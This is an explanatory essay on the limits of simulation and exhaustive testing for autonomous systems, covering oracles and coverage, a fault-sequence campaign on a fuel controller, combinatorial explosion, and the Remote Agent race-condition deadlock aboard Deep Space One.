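# Exhaustive simulation and its limits in validating autonomous systems

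## What simulation testing checks, and what brute force means

Simulation testing means running a control system against a computer model of its surroundings and checking how it behaves. Engineers use it for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, factory machines and robots, partly because a simulated crash hurts nobody. The system they check, whether a motor controller or a whole self-driving car, is called the system under test.

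*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for an IEEE working group, defines an autonomous system as one that decides for itself how to achieve the goals people give it, with little human intervention and in complex, unpredictable surroundings. The definition doesn't depend on intelligence. A robot in an assembly plant counts as automated rather than autonomous, even if it is quite clever, because its environment is so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do.

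### One run, step by step

As a sample requirement, Leahy and colleagues say that a car that sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet (about three metres) away. To test this, an engineer might simulate a wet street, with the car doing 50 km/h and a pedestrian standing in its lane 40 metres ahead (these figures are only for illustration).

1. The simulator computes what the car's sensors would pick up at this instant, such as a camera image, radar echoes and wheel speed, and passes it to the system under test.
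2. The system under test processes that input and issues a command, for example to brake.
3. The simulator applies the command to its model of the car and moves the whole scene forward by a small time step, perhaps a fiftieth of a second.
4. The simulator computes fresh sensor input from the changed scene, and the cycle repeats until the car stops, hits something or runs out of time.
5. The oracle, which is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed, gives its verdict on the recorded behaviour.

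Simulating ten seconds takes 500 passes through this loop. Suppose the car can slow by 4 metres per second every second on the wet road. It then needs about 24 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If the software takes half a second to react, the car covers another 7 metres first and stops 9 metres from the pedestrian. If the software takes a full second, the car stops 2 metres away. That second run passes an oracle that tests only for collisions but fails one that requires the car to stay at least ten feet from the pedestrian.

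This kind of test is closed-loop, because each command changes what the sensors receive next. An open-loop test replays recorded data, which a brake command can't change. Replay can show whether the software detected the pedestrian, but not where the car would have ended up. Both kinds are common. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, cite an earlier survey of automated driving that covered 37 datasets for open-loop testing and 22 virtual environments for closed-loop testing.

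Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, put the ingredients of a test into a formula:

θ = (S, E, T, O)

S is the subject, the system under test. A different configuration of the same vehicle counts as a different subject. E is the environment, which is everything in the universe outside the subject; a simulator models a small fraction of it. T is the task, a sequence of actions such as a list of waypoints. O is the oracle, a function that takes the expected and actual behaviour and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

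The oracle is hard to write because no two stops by a car are identical. The expected behaviour is therefore a whole class of behaviours ("any stop at ten feet or more"), rather than a single value as it is for a function that adds two numbers, and somebody has to draw the boundary of that class. Birchler and colleagues report that nobody has a fully automatic way of doing this for autonomous vehicles and drones, and that numerical safety measures do not always agree with people's own sense of what is safe. Even a perfect oracle would leave open the question of simulator credibility, which is how far a result in the simulator holds on a real street.

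### Verification, validation and what sits in the loop

Leahy and colleagues informally define verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation means determining whether those requirements were right for the conditions the system will meet. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) phrases this as "Did I build (or ask for) the right system?"

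A system can pass verification and fail validation, as the ten-foot rule shows. A car that stops ten feet from every pedestrian it sees satisfies the rule, but beside a busy bus stop it may never move again. More runs judged by the same rule will not expose this problem, because the rule is the oracle. A simulation run is primarily verification. It helps with validation only to the extent that the simulated situations and the oracle reflect what people need from the system. Researchers in this field do not always distinguish the terms, and Araujo and colleagues explicitly use "testing" for all of it.

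Simulation tests also differ in how much of the real system they contain. With a model in the loop, engineers simulate both the controller and the world, often before anyone has written the final code. With software in the loop, the real code runs on an ordinary computer. Hardware in the loop replaces parts of the simulation with physical components. In an example from Ebert and Weyrich (2019, *IEEE Software*), a real camera faces a screen showing traffic videos. A more elaborate version replaces the simulated traffic with moving robots, so that engineers can also test real radar and lidar (laser ranging). Ebert and Weyrich also describe vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a driver takes a real car across empty ground while watching simulated traffic.

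Tests for autonomous space missions follow a similar order. According to the aerospace company GMV's *HRAF exploration* (2020), they start with a model in the loop, move to a computer representative of the one on board (processor in the loop) and finish with hardware.

These choices affect how many runs are practical. Software can run faster than real time and on thousands of machines at once, if the simulation needs little enough computation. A physical camera takes a full second to record a second of video, and every parallel run needs another camera. High-volume testing is therefore mostly testing of models and software.

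### Scenarios, parameters and coverage

A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, for example "a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of an approaching car." A parameter is a quantity in the scenario that can take different values, such as the pedestrian's walking speed. Once every parameter has a value, the scenario is concrete and a simulator can run it.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the streets of one city, in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. The term comes from the car industry, and Leahy and colleagues quote a definition that allows limits on surroundings, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. They add that robots in people's homes will face situations that vary in other ways, and that the concept needs to be extended to cover them.

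Coverage is the share of a defined set of cases that a team has tested. For example, five car speeds, four walking speeds and three road surfaces make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 concrete scenarios, and a team that has run 45 of them has covered 75 per cent.

That coverage percentage depends entirely on which scenarios are in the set. Full coverage of the sixty scenarios gives no information about how the system handles a child on a scooter, because none of them includes a scooter. Araujo and colleagues reviewed 195 studies, selected from 10,735, and found that many lacked any rigorous measure of how efficient, effective or adequate their testing was.

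### Two things called brute force

Brute-force testing is testing by volume, and engineers use the phrase for two activities that have little else in common.

One approach is exhaustive simulation, which tests every case on a list. The engineer writes a finite model of the inputs and disturbances and runs the simulator on everything the model allows, which would be easy for the sixty scenarios above. If the system passes every run, no case on the list breaks the requirement, at least in the simulator.

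The other is accumulating experience, through random simulated runs or real miles on the road, without working through a complete list of cases. The engineer hopes that after enough runs or miles the dangerous situations will have turned up, or that their absence gives some indication of how rare they are. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers and spoke to practitioners. They encountered the argument that some millions of kilometres of test driving would establish safety statistically, and the reply that so much driving is too expensive and can still miss rare errors. In *Autonomy testing*, an article in the magazine of the engineering society SAE, the engineer David Agnew gives a larger target of 500 million to a billion miles without an accident, and says that nobody could drive that far even in a decade.

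Ebert and Weyrich's article shows how easily simulation testing and brute force are confused. Its central table compares ten ways of validating autonomous systems and marks each with a plus, a zero or a minus. The version below shortens their lists of weaknesses.

| Method | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with model, software or hardware in the loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Brute force for high coverage; much computing power; only known scenarios; incomplete scenario banks |
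| Function test | 0 | + | + | Not enough to validate a complete system |
| Integration test | 0 | + | + | Many interfaces; faults hard to locate |
| Fault injection | − | + | − | Needs detailed knowledge of the system |
| Negative requirements (misuse and abuse cases) | 0 | + | + | Hard to set up systematically |
| Failure mode and fault tree analysis | 0 | + | + | Depends on human knowledge; laborious |
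| Experiments and empirical tests | + | + | 0 | Laborious; little automation |
| Quality tests, such as penetration testing | − | − | + | Often not enough for whole-system safety and security |
| Brute-force use in the real world | 0 | + | − | High effort; unclear coverage; mostly redundant cases |
| Intelligent validation | + | + | + | High set-up effort; much computing power; few mature tools |

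The phrase turns up in two rows. In the simulation row it is a weakness, alongside the need for much computing power and the restriction to known scenarios. In the ninth row it names a method of its own, which takes place on the road. The article then has a section headed "Brute Force", and a reader coming from the simulation row would expect to find simulation there. Instead the section describes engineers driving a finished vehicle in real traffic and logging its sensor data. The difficulty it raises is the amount of data, 100 gigabytes per kilometre from one stereo camera. (A later article by the same two authors, InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, has 100 gigabytes per minute, which is the same figure only at 60 km/h.)

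The mix-up matters because an objection to one kind of brute force may not apply to another. "Tests only for known scenarios" is a fair complaint against a list and against random simulated runs, since a simulator can only generate situations that its model contains. It does not apply to road driving, where a car can meet situations that nobody thought of. Ebert and Weyrich credit road driving with "comprehensive view and coverage" and, in the next column, fault it for "unclear coverage". Both could be true in a loose sense, but nobody can calculate coverage as a percentage without a defined set of situations. When Ebert writes in his editor's note that brute force "won't help, due to complexity and cost", the reader cannot tell which kind he means.

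The marks deserve some caution because they are the judgement of two experienced practitioners, and the article reports no experiment behind them. A single mark covers model, software and hardware in the loop, although these differ a great deal in cost. The table lists the need for a lot of computing power as a weakness of simulation, but it lists the same weakness for intelligent validation, the only method with three plusses and the one the authors work on. Intelligent validation includes cognitive testing, their name for software that helps select and generate test cases.

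Still, the simulation row raises a real issue, since several authors distinguish systems for which a list of cases could be complete from systems for which it could not. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, make this distinction within a single Mars rover. They expect traditional checking tools to cope with the controllers for devices such as wheels, which are fairly small programs. The planner, which decides what the rover does next, searches very large sets of possible states for intricate solutions and has to adapt to circumstances, some of which "may be unknown at design time". Distant spacecraft must also work for long periods without supervision. Leahy and colleagues hold that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the primary means of verifying autonomous systems. The Future of Life Institute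 goes further, stating in its document that the range of inputs to AI systems is too large to test exhaustively "or even representatively".

Together, these positions amount to the claim that brute force, in the sense of listing and simulating every case, suits bounded electro-mechanical systems, such as a motor controller with a few inputs and known disturbances, but fails for autonomous systems with a wide operating scope. It fails, on this view, both because there are too many cases to run and because there are some that nobody has listed. The claim could be wrong if a small controller has more cases than it seems to, or if an autonomous system needs far fewer than its surroundings suggest.

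## Where exhaustive simulation works

Exhaustive simulation has worked on at least one control system of realistic size, a fuel controller for a petrol engine. The controller is meant to keep the engine properly supplied with fuel even when a sensor briefly fails. It is one of the examples that come with Simulink, a commercial program for modelling and simulating control systems. In *System Level Formal Verification via Model Checking Driven Simulation*, Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2013) simulated the controller under all 4,023,955 sequences of sensor faults that their fault model allowed.

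### The fuel controller, step by step

The engine and its controller have infinitely many possible states, because quantities such as pressure vary continuously. Mancini and colleagues listed the things that could go wrong, which they call disturbances, rather than the states, and used the simulator to compute the consequences. This is enough because the system is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same disturbances always lead to the same behaviour.

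1. They chose the disturbances. Three sensors can fail, and a failed sensor recovers after one second.
2. They limited each run to 100 seconds and let faults begin only at whole seconds. A scenario is then a list of 100 entries, each of which is either "nothing" or the name of a sensor.
3. They wrote rules for which lists are admissible, in the form of a finite automaton (a set of states with permitted moves between them). Such rules can forbid one fault straight after another, for example, or cap the number of faults in a run.
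4. CMurphi, a model checker (a program that normally proves properties of a finite model by visiting all its states), followed every path of 100 moves through the automaton. In about 29 minutes it produced all the admissible sequences and no others, in a file of 3.5 gigabytes.
5. They split the file into 64 equal parts, one for each of 64 copies of the simulator. Another program turned each part into a script of simulator commands, which took less than a minute.
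6. The 64 simulators ran their scripts on ordinary quad-core PCs. The oracle was a monitor built into the model, which checked that a variable for the fuel-air mixture never stayed at 0 for more than one second. On a violation its output changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, so a violation between two readings can't slip past.

The scripts save time by not repeating shared beginnings. Suppose two 100-second fault sequences are identical for the first 70 seconds. Running both from the start takes 200 simulated seconds. If the simulator saves its complete state at second 70, it can load that state and simulate only the last 30 seconds of the second sequence, for a total of 130. A saved state took up about 150 kilobytes, and each simulator had room for 100,000 of them. The script-writing program looked for the points where sequences branch, saved the states there and deleted those that no later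 sequence would need. The method requires a fully simulated engine because nobody can return a real one to an exact earlier state.

With saved states, the 64 simulators finished in 3 days and 9 hours. Without them, the same job took 12 days and 23 hours, or 3.8 times as long. Simulated time fell much more than running time, since the simulators could skip 92 per cent of each sequence on average. Saving and loading the states presumably took up much of the difference. On eight simulators the job took almost 30 days even with saved states, and the researchers abandoned the version without them after 50 days.

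Mancini and colleagues chose their fault model because they knew the controller would pass every run, and it did. A campaign stops when it finds a failure, so a system that passes takes the longest to check and is the hardest test of speed. The study is good evidence that a campaign of this size is feasible, but it was not a search for unknown faults in the controller.

### A count small enough to do by hand

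A slightly simpler fault model illustrates where such numbers come from. It has three kinds of fault and 100 one-second steps, with at most one fault per step and two per run.

- There is 1 case with no fault.
- A single fault can be of 3 kinds and fall in any of 100 steps, which makes 300 cases.
- Two faults can fall in 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of steps, and each pair allows 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of kinds, which makes 44,550 cases.

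1 + 300 + 44,550 = 44,851

At one second of computing per case, a single computer can run the whole list in about 12.5 hours. The fuel controller's sequences took longer, roughly 18 seconds each without saved states. At that speed, the list would take about nine days on one simulator, or three and a half hours on 64.

Allowing a third fault adds 27 × 161,700 = 4,365,900 cases, so the list becomes almost a hundred times as long. This is roughly the size of the list in the 2013 study, and the resemblance is no accident. Mancini and colleagues do not state a limit on the total number of faults, but they report six counts, for horizons from 50 to 100 seconds, and all six fit the same rule exactly. The rule is at most three faults in a run, never in adjacent seconds and never in the last second. For 100 seconds it gives

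1 + 3 × 99 + 9 × 4,753 + 27 × 147,440 = 4,023,955

Without the cap on the number of faults, this list would be far too long for any computer to handle.

### From four million sequences to 200 million

Ten years later, Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2023), from the same group at Sapienza University of Rome, extended the method in *Optimising Highly-Parallel Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They worked with a converter that lowers a voltage (for example from a laptop's battery to its processor), the autopilot of the Apollo 11 lunar module, and the fuel controller again, with a different set of faults.

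| System | Time steps | Possible inputs per step | Sequences | Average time per simulation | Estimated speedup from saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage converter | 60 | 25 | 49,971,109 | 80 s | 5.8 to 6.0 times |
| Apollo autopilot | 100 | 432 | 107,535,209 | 60 s | 7.9 to 8.7 times |
| Fuel controller | 100 | 6 | 195,869,671 | 40 s | 6.3 to 7.3 times |

The speedups are estimates, because running all these campaigns in full would have taken too long. The researchers ran a random mix of 100,000 simulator commands for each system, measured the average time per command and calculated the rest from that average. This study is therefore weaker evidence than the 2013 study, in which the simulators ran the whole list.

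The running times are harder to trust than the speedups. At 40 seconds each, the 195.9 million fuel-control sequences would keep 1,024 processors busy for about 89 days, and a sevenfold speedup would cut that to 13. This fits the paper's summary, in which such jobs take a few weeks on a computing cluster. In the paper's chart, though, the same job takes 6,937 days with saved states, and 110 days even on 65,536 processors. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 500, so they can't both be right. If the error is only one of scale, it doesn't affect the speedups, because they are ratios.

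The gain also depends on small saved states, which in these models were a few dozen kilobytes at most. Mancini and colleagues recalculated their results assuming that saving and loading took 100 times as long. The speedup disappeared for the voltage converter and fell to roughly twofold for the other two systems.

Running the sequences in random order helps engineers who can't wait for the simulator to finish the whole list. If exactly one of n sequences makes the system fail, the chance that the first j runs all miss it is 1 − j/n. After 150 million of the fuel-control sequences, this chance is still 23 per cent. A fixed order gives no such figure, because the bad sequence might be the last one.

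By 2024, members of the group had also started using random samples. In *Scaling up statistical model checking of cyber-physical systems via algorithm ensemble* (2024), Picchiami, Parmentier and colleagues, including Mancini and Tronci, write that simulating every plausible scenario "is rarely possible in practice", and they estimate a system's performance from random scenarios instead. In *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*, Picchiami applies this approach to the Apollo autopilot, with sensor faults that arrive at random moments, on average every four seconds. Because a fault can arrive at any moment, no finite list can include all the possible faults.

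Sampling sometimes took many simulations too. In the most extreme of Picchiami's comparisons, one sampling method needed 31 million more simulations than another, several times the length of the 2013 list. If a list is short enough, running all of it can take fewer simulations than making a very precise estimate from a sample, and it gives a definite answer.

### What the system has to be like

The fuel controller suited exhaustive simulation mainly because few kinds of events could affect it. Each second had at most four possible outcomes (one of three faults, or none), and the rules kept faults rare. The runs were also short, which limited the number of sequences. Under the same rules, going from 50 to 100 seconds raised that number about ninefold, from 448,105 to 4,023,955.

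The researchers also had an environment simple enough to describe in full and an oracle that needed no judgement, only one variable and one time limit. A city car could have an oracle nearly as simple, such as the rule about stopping ten feet from a pedestrian, but nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might do.

The number of runs depends only on the disturbance model, so a larger controller makes each run slower but does not add any runs. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that brute force suits "bounded electro-mechanical systems", because whether it works may depend more on how many disturbances and varying inputs a machine faces than on the machine's size or complexity.

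It also helps if the system has few discrete modes, meaning distinct ways of operating such as "all sensors working" and "one sensor lost". With fewer modes, a pass on the list is better evidence about the cases in between, though the list is no shorter.

### Between the tested cases

Any finite list of test cases leaves gaps. The 2013 list includes faults at 12 and 13 seconds, but none at 12.4 seconds. For many physical systems, engineers can infer from the tested cases what would happen between them.

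A car on the wet road in the earlier example slows by 4 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance in metres is v²/8, where v is its speed in metres per second. It needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 35 metres from 60 km/h. Each extra km/h adds about 1.2 metres near 60 km/h and less at lower speeds. An engineer who has measured the stopping distance at every whole km/h up to 60 therefore knows it to within 1.2 metres at all the speeds in between.

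*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the essays that the computer scientist David Parnas submitted when he resigned from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme on computing. His argument about why software is unreliable starts with systems that can be described by continuous functions. In such a system, he writes, small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs, so there can be "no hidden surprises". Engineers still have to test that every component stays within its normal operating range, but if it does, the mathematics rules out surprises.

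Continuity alone does not rule out a narrow spike between two test points, so engineers also need a limit on how fast the output can change, such as the 1.2 metres per km/h for the car. Parnas's version implies such a limit with the word "correspondingly".

Software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs, because a branch in the program can send them down completely different paths. Suppose a car's braking software looks up the brake pressure in a table with one entry for speeds up to 53 km/h and another for speeds from 54 km/h. At 53.5 km/h it finds no entry and does nothing. Tests at 50, 53, 54 and 60 km/h all pass, and the physics of braking would not reveal the gap. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that a few sample points support wide inferences about a physical product, but limited testing can rarely provide compelling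 evidence of how software behaves under all conditions.

Parnas describes two other kinds of system that engineers can check thoroughly. The first has so few states that engineers can test them all. The second is a hybrid, such as a circuit with a few diodes, which has a small number of discrete modes and behaves continuously within each, so engineers can list the modes and analyse each one with ordinary mathematics. Neither method works for large programs, because they have enormous numbers of states and their behaviour is not continuous.

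The fuel controller also contains software, so testing faults at 12 and 13 seconds may not cover what happens between them. Mancini and colleagues argue that no physical system can withstand disturbances arbitrarily close together, so engineers can model any operating conditions as precisely as they like by choosing a small enough time step. This is a reason to think that a suitable step exists, but it doesn't show that one second is small enough for this controller. Halving the step to half a second would raise the hand count from 44,851 cases to 179,701, about four times as many. With up to three faults, it would multiply the number of cases by about eight.

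### A simple function with too many inputs

A function can be easy to describe and still have too many cases to list. Consider a circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers and reports whether the first is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Each number has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so there are 2^64 pairs, or about 18 billion billion. At a million comparisons per second, checking them all takes about 585,000 years. An article on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, uses the same example and arrives at 565,000 years on a modern server. (It gives the number of comparisons as 2^32, which at that speed would take little more than an hour.)

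A designer can build the comparator from 32 identical stages, each of which takes one bit from each number and the result so far ("smaller", "equal" or "larger"). Each stage has only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases, so an engineer can test them all and then reason about the chain. This method relies on the circuit's repeated structure. Continuity doesn't help, because the answer flips as soon as one number overtakes the other. Parnas gives this kind of repetition as the reason computer hardware is usually reliable despite its vast number of states, and adds that software seldom has it.

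### What the list leaves out

In *Simulator Semantics for System Level Formal Verification* (2015), Mancini, Mari and colleagues call a campaign of this kind exhaustive only "with respect to the set of admissible disturbance sequences".

The group's work on the fuel controller shows how much depends on the chosen set of faults. The Simulink model has four sensors. Three of them could fail in the 2013 study, two in an example from 2015 and all four in 2023. Every fault lasted one second in 2013, while faults in 2023 lasted between three and seventeen time steps, so the 2013 list has no long faults and the 2023 list has no very short ones. Each list was complete by its own rules, but neither contains the other. Neither list includes two sensors being out of action at the same time, or a sensor that drifts slowly from the true value instead of failing outright.

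The Apollo lunar module's autopilot turns the craft with 16 small jets, but in the 2023 study only jets 14 and 15 can become unavailable, and jet 14 only immediately after a request to turn in one particular direction. Mancini and colleagues say they chose their constraints to produce about 50, 100 and 200 million sequences for the three systems. That is reasonable in a study of simulation speed, but even if the autopilot passed all 107,535,209 of its sequences, the result would not show how it handles the loss of any of the other 14 jets.

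Writing rules is still better than writing scenarios one by one. According to the same paper, nobody can tell whether a hand-made collection of scenarios represents all the situations of interest. The rules for the fuel controller take up half a dozen lines, and an engine specialist could read them and object that a certain sensor often fails for longer than they allow. But the specialist may not think of every missing fault, and the model checker will not add any that the rules omit.

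## How the number of cases outgrows any computer

Without rules to keep faults rare, any of four outcomes could occur in each of the fuel controller's 100 seconds, which makes 4^100 sequences, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Engineers call this growth combinatorial explosion. Every extra parameter, time step or pedestrian multiplies the number of cases.

### A robot crossing a street

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a street. An engineer describes the situation with 20 parameters, such as the robot's load, the width of the road, the amount of rain and the speed of an approaching car, and picks five values for each. The first parameter alone gives 5 cases. Each of those can occur with any of the five values of the second parameter, which makes 25, and a third parameter makes it 125. In general, n parameters with v values each give v^n cases. For the robot this is

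5^20 = 95,367,431,640,625

or about 9.5 × 10^13.

If a crossing lasts 10 seconds and the simulators run in real time, a team with 10,000 of them would need about 3,000 years. Simulators a thousand times as fast would finish in three years, but four more parameters would raise that to about 1,900 years.

An engineer can check a system with a huge number of possible cases if it splits into parts that can be tested separately. The comparator circuit has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, but checking it takes only 12 cases per stage. If the robot's 20 parameters fell into four groups of five that didn't affect one another, testing each group separately would take 4 × 5^5 = 12,500 runs, which a single simulator could finish in a day and a half. But someone would have to justify the split, and some parameters don't fit in any one group. Rain, for example, affects what the camera sees, how well the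 wheels grip and how fast people walk.

Testers also save runs by trying only the hardest cases, on the assumption that a system that copes with those will cope with easier ones. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that this assumption fails for AI driving systems. He cites simulation experiments in which success in the most difficult situations did not guarantee success in easier ones, such as the same situation with fewer obstacles around the car. If that holds generally, a system that passes in heavy traffic still needs to be tested with only one other car.

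### Other people and finer steps

Every person or vehicle near the robot adds parameters. Suppose a pedestrian has four (starting point, walking speed, direction and the moment of stepping off the kerb), again with five values each. That pedestrian can behave in 5^4 = 625 ways. Two such pedestrians have 625 × 625 = 390,625 combinations of behaviours, and k actors with m possible behaviours each have m^k. If the actors have different numbers of behaviours, the total is the product of those numbers. Adding one such pedestrian to the robot's original 20 parameters raises the simulation time from 3,000 years to about 1.9 million.

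Some of these combinations are duplicates, because swapping two identical pedestrians changes nothing. With two pedestrians, an engineer can drop nearly half of the combinations. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to arrange five pedestrians, so dropping duplicates cuts the number of cases almost 120-fold, but about 800 billion remain.

For cars, Sifakis describes the number of cases as the product of two kinds of variety. Tests have to cover different road layouts, such as roundabouts, motorway slip roads and junctions with stop signs, and, on each layout, the possible positions and speeds of the car and everything around it.

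The choice of five values per parameter is itself arbitrary. A walking speed can be any number in a range, so a list of values is really a grid laid over a continuous quantity. If the engineer rescales every range to run from 0 to 1 and places the test points a distance ε apart, each quantity has about 1/ε values, and d quantities together have

(1/ε)^d

A spacing of 0.2 gives the 5^20 cases above. Halving the spacing doubles the number of values for each of the 20 parameters, which multiplies the total by 2^20, or about a million. The 10,000 simulators would then need about 3 billion years.

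Testing the car's stopping distance at every whole km/h was easy because only one quantity varied, so halving the spacing only doubles the work. For the robot, the engineer could use a limit on how fast its behaviour can change to work out how small ε has to be, but the exponent would still be 20.

### Eight hours of work

So far the robot has crossed one street. In an eight-hour shift, things keep happening to it. Suppose that in each minute there are four options: nothing happens, someone steps in front of the robot, a parked car pulls out, or the robot loses its satellite positioning. With b options at each of T steps there are b^T sequences, so a shift of 480 minutes has

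4^480 ≈ 10^289

Each extra minute multiplies this number by four. A computer a thousand times as fast could therefore handle shifts only about five minutes longer.

A cap on the number of events makes the list manageable, as it did for the fuel controller. With at most two events in a shift, the count is

1 + 3 × 480 + 9 × 114,960 = 1,036,081

where 114,960 is the number of pairs of minutes. Each run lasts eight hours, so 10,000 simulators working in real time would need about five weeks. Allowing a third event would raise the count to about 496 million and the time to 45 years.

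The cap assumes that shifts with three or more events are too rare to matter, which is much more reasonable for hardware faults than for encounters with pedestrians. If events come at random about once in 100 hours, as hardware faults might, only one shift in roughly 12,500 has three or more. If they come about once an hour, as pedestrians might, the capped list covers only a little over 1 per cent of shifts.

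The list also allows only one event per minute, so it never includes someone stepping out just as the satellite signal fails. It treats the street as fixed, and combining the million sequences with the 5^20 descriptions of a crossing gives about 10^20 cases. The list can also miss a problem that builds up slowly, for example if each loss of positioning leaves a small error in the robot's map and the tenth loss puts the robot in the road.

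### The order of steps inside the computer

The growth so far comes from the robot's surroundings, but there is also a source inside its own computer. The software usually consists of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. A scheduler decides when to switch between them. If one thread has m steps and another has n, each keeps its own internal order, and the scheduler can interleave them in

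(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

ways. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings. Three threads of ten steps have about 5.6 × 10^12, and two threads of 100 steps have about 9 × 10^58.

Most of these orders lead to the same result, because the threads are usually working on different data. Trouble can arise where they share something. Suppose the robot's planning thread does two things in a row:

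1. It checks whether there is a report of a new obstacle.
2. If there is none, it goes to sleep until a signal wakes it.

Another thread reports an obstacle and sends the signal. If the report comes before step 1, the planning thread finds it. If it comes after step 2, the signal wakes the planning thread. But if it comes between the two steps, the planning thread has already looked and found nothing, and the signal has no effect because the thread is still awake. The planning thread then goes to sleep with the report unread. This is the only faulty order of the three, and the gap between the two instructions is tiny.

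Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which thread runs first. The usual fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. Putting both steps inside one leaves only the two harmless orders.

### Why autonomy makes testing harder

Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, gives three reasons why autonomous systems are harder to test than conventional spacecraft controllers. In the conventional arrangement, people on Earth decide what the spacecraft should do and start a prepared sequence of commands. Pecheur calls this open-loop control. (The term has a different meaning here from "open-loop test", which replays recorded data.)

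Testers can attach their equipment to the channel that carries the command sequences and run each sequence in turn. An autonomous system instead makes its own decisions on board, including which task gets the power or the camera. Testers therefore have fewer places to attach their equipment and find it harder to steer the system into the exact behaviour they want to examine.

Pecheur argues that the range of situations to test is "incomparably larger" for an autonomous system than for one under open-loop control. Under open-loop control, experts on the ground work out a response when something unexpected happens. An autonomous program has to contain, at least implicitly, a response to every combination of events that might occur. Its response can also depend on its current configuration and, if it learns, on its history.

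The number of things that can happen to a spacecraft is the same whether it is autonomous or under open-loop control. Under open-loop control, nobody tests the experts on every possible emergency, because people trust their judgement. Autonomy moves that judgement into software, which then has to be tested. Brat and Jonsson describe the ability to adapt to many circumstances as the strength of autonomous systems, but also as their main weakness for validation.

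Pecheur's remaining reason is concurrency. The parts of an autonomous controller run at the same time and interact, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. A successful test therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will handle even the tested scenario correctly the next time.

Some engineers thought autonomy was less of a change from earlier systems. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, the report on a NASA program that ran a spacecraft by itself, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) wrote that the program's autonomous behaviour was "not qualitatively different" from that of conventional fault protection or attitude control (the software that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way). Those functions also act without waiting for an operator, and engineers gain confidence in them through testing. Bernard and colleagues also acknowledged that checking every situation would take an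 unmanageably large number of tests. Both sides therefore accept that nobody could test everything, though they disagree about how unusual the problem is.

### Remote Agent on the ground

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a program called Remote Agent to control Deep Space One, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. Operators could give the program a goal, such as photographing certain asteroids, without specifying the commands. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

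Before the flight, *Validation and Verification of the Remote Agent for Spacecraft Autonomy* argued that testing every path through the program, the method used for traditional flight software, was not feasible for software that must respond in "an immense number of situations". *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) lists 20 parameters that describe the planner's input. Even with each parameter already reduced to between two and ten values, there are about 30 billion combinations before mission rules exclude some of them.

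The team took six work-weeks to run and analyse 289 cases. At that pace, all 30 billion would take one person about 12 million years. A faster computer would not have helped much, because people spent most of that time studying the results and updating the tests whenever the planner's model of the spacecraft changed.

The whole system went through tests on a series of machines, some much closer to the real spacecraft than others. Bernard and colleagues give these numbers:

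| Test machine | What it contained | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstation | The team's own simulators | 269 of the planner, on each of six software releases |
| Babybed | Ordinary processor, the team's own simulators | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor, the mission's official simulators | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware | 10, on each of two releases |
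| Deep Space One testbed | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware | 2, on the final release |

On the simplest machines, the simulator could skip idle periods and complete a six-day mission in less than an hour. The most realistic machines ran only in real time, and other teams needed them too. The Remote Agent team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore tested a wide range of situations on the simplest machines and used the most realistic ones mainly for the scenario it expected to fly.

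This effort found many faults, though accounts differ on how many. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports more than 800 in six months, while *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) reports 100 to 200 in 18 months. The two groups may have counted different things.

### The deadlock in flight

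Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on Monday 17 May 1999. A message confirming this reached the ground at 11:04 am Pacific time. The program drew up a plan, took navigation pictures, dealt with a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about 7 am on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. Pecheur writes that this was "a few hours" after the takeover, but it was about 20 hours according to the times given by Nayak and colleagues.

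The executive had stopped, but the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team used low-level commands to collect as much information as possible, then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that carried out plans. Without it, a race between two of the executive's threads had ended in deadlock, with each thread waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

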